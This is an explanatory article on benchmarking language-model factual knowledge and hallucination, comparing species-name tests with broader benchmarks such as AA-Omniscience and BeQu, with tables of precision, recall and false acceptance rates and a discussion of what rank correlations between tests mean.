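|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | 7 |

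Llama accepted more than twice as many subjects as DeepSeek but invented a third as many facts. A false acceptance rate alone would make DeepSeek look much safer than Llama.

One of the invented subjects is the "iPhone 19 Pro", which, like an invented species name, could later become real.

### What species names do better

The main advantage of a taxonomic database over these sources is that it provides reference answers about obscure species, even those with no encyclopaedia article.

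Short answers are also much faster to mark. A program can compare tens of thousands of family names with a list in seconds, whereas Braslavski and colleagues needed 36 hours on one graphics card to check a single model's statements about 3,000 subjects. Giordano and Razniewski used only 500 of their 10,000 subjects in the main comparison to keep the work manageable.

Scientific names are also less ambiguous than most names. Among the 40,914 rivers with English Wikipedia pages, Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 names that were not unique. Wikipedia alone has eight Colorado Rivers. Rare subjects are especially likely to share a name, so a model may accurately describe a different river with the same name, and a search of training text will count documents about other rivers. Homonyms and synonyms cause similar problems for species, but taxonomic databases usually record them.

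Another advantage is that taxonomic records normally state when a name was published. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues had to estimate when the information needed to answer each question first became public, and for some questions they could not.

### What they leave out

Giordano and Razniewski criticise fixed questions in general because such questions can only test knowledge that the researchers thought to ask about. Because the facts in a taxonomic record are formulaic, a test based on the checklist would give no credit to a model that knows a beetle kills pine trees but doesn't remember its family. Open-ended requests would reveal such knowledge, but somebody would have to check the answers.

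Few people ask a chatbot which family a moss belongs to, whereas the questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* reflect what users look up, and the six fields in AA-Omniscience account for 44% of US wages. Taxonomic tests are directly relevant to people who build biodiversity databases or identify organisms. For most other users, the value of these tests depends on whether the results apply to other subjects.

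Tests that use photographs measure a different skill. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025), for example, required models to identify insects from images and answer "Unknown" when unsure. The best models scored over 90% on the order but at most 3% on the species.

### Do results on species predict results on other subjects?

Model rankings in one subject do not reliably hold in another. On AA-Omniscience in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus did best on law, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. None of these results directly compares knowledge of species with knowledge of law, but they suggest that even a broad science score would be a poor way to choose a model for legal work.

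BeQu provides a more direct comparison because Giordano and Razniewski used the same prompt for 100 subjects in each of ten categories. The table shows five of those categories.

| Subject | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 72% | 22% | 46% | 30% |
| Plants | 72% | 17% | 45% | 23% |
| Places | 68% | 21% | 39% | 19% |
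| People | 69% | 14% | 29% | 13% |
| Events | 58% | 40% | 39% | 37% |

On a score that combines precision and recall, GPT-5.4 beat DeepSeek in eight of the ten categories, all except animals and plants. A researcher who tested only organisms would have ranked DeepSeek first, mainly because it gave more facts.

GPT-5.4's precision was nearly the same for animals and people, but it returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people and for no more than 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it more reluctant to discuss people. DeepSeek's precision fell from 46% on animals to 29% on people. A test using only species would not have shown GPT-5.4's higher rate of empty lists for people, and would have underestimated how often DeepSeek makes unsupported claims about them.

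Abstention can also vary with the kind of question. Bang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the Wikipedia questions, which have answers, but accepted 83% of the invented species. The Wikipedia questions asked for one precise fact, while those about invented species asked for a general description. A model may decline to give an exact date but still write a vague paragraph about a plant.

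### What a correlation of 0.59 means

Bang and colleagues also compared how 13 models ranked on two sets of invented names: the mixed names of organisms and medicines, and the made-up businesses, events and products. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.59, which they describe as strong consistency. This value means that the two tests put 62 of the 78 possible pairs of models in the same order and 16 in the opposite order.

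Leaving out the medicines changes little. With organisms alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.62.

Five models account for all of this agreement. The three Llama 3.1 models had the lowest false acceptance rates on both tests, and the two Mistral models had the highest. Among the other eight, which include GPT-4o and both Claude models, the two tests ranked only 12 of 28 pairs in the same order, slightly fewer than chance would produce. Removing the extremes weakens almost any correlation, but here it eliminated the agreement entirely. The two tests can therefore identify models that are unusually likely or unlikely to accept invented things in general, but they can't be used to predict whether a typical model that does slightly better on species will also do better on businesses.

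The sample is also small, with only 13 models. If they were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.8. The models are not fully independent, since they come from six model families. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the rates.

Species tests do not always agree closely with one another either. In the same data, models' results on invented plants and invented bacteria have a correlation of 0.77, but the correlation is only 0.56 between animals and plants and 0.59 between animals and bacteria. Results on invented animals therefore predict a model's rank on invented plants about as well as results on the mixed names predict its rank on businesses, events and products. A test meant to cover all organisms should sample each major group.

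Artificial Analysis calculated a much higher correlation, 0.991, between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience. The average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models gained an advantage from training on the public questions. However, the developers chose the public questions to match the full set in subject and difficulty. The correlation shows that one sample of these questions can stand in for another, but it doesn't show that scores on them predict scores on questions about species.

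Model size can also make scores on unrelated tests correlate. On BeQu, the overall scores of ten open models had a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. If larger models do better on both mosses and court cases, scores on the two will correlate across a mixed group of models, even if moss scores can't be used to predict which of two similar models knows more law. A fairer study would compare models of similar size, using the same prompt and the same frequency bands for each subject. It should also compare accuracy and abstention separately, because BeQu's results on people suggest that a model can change how readily it answers without becoming less accurate.
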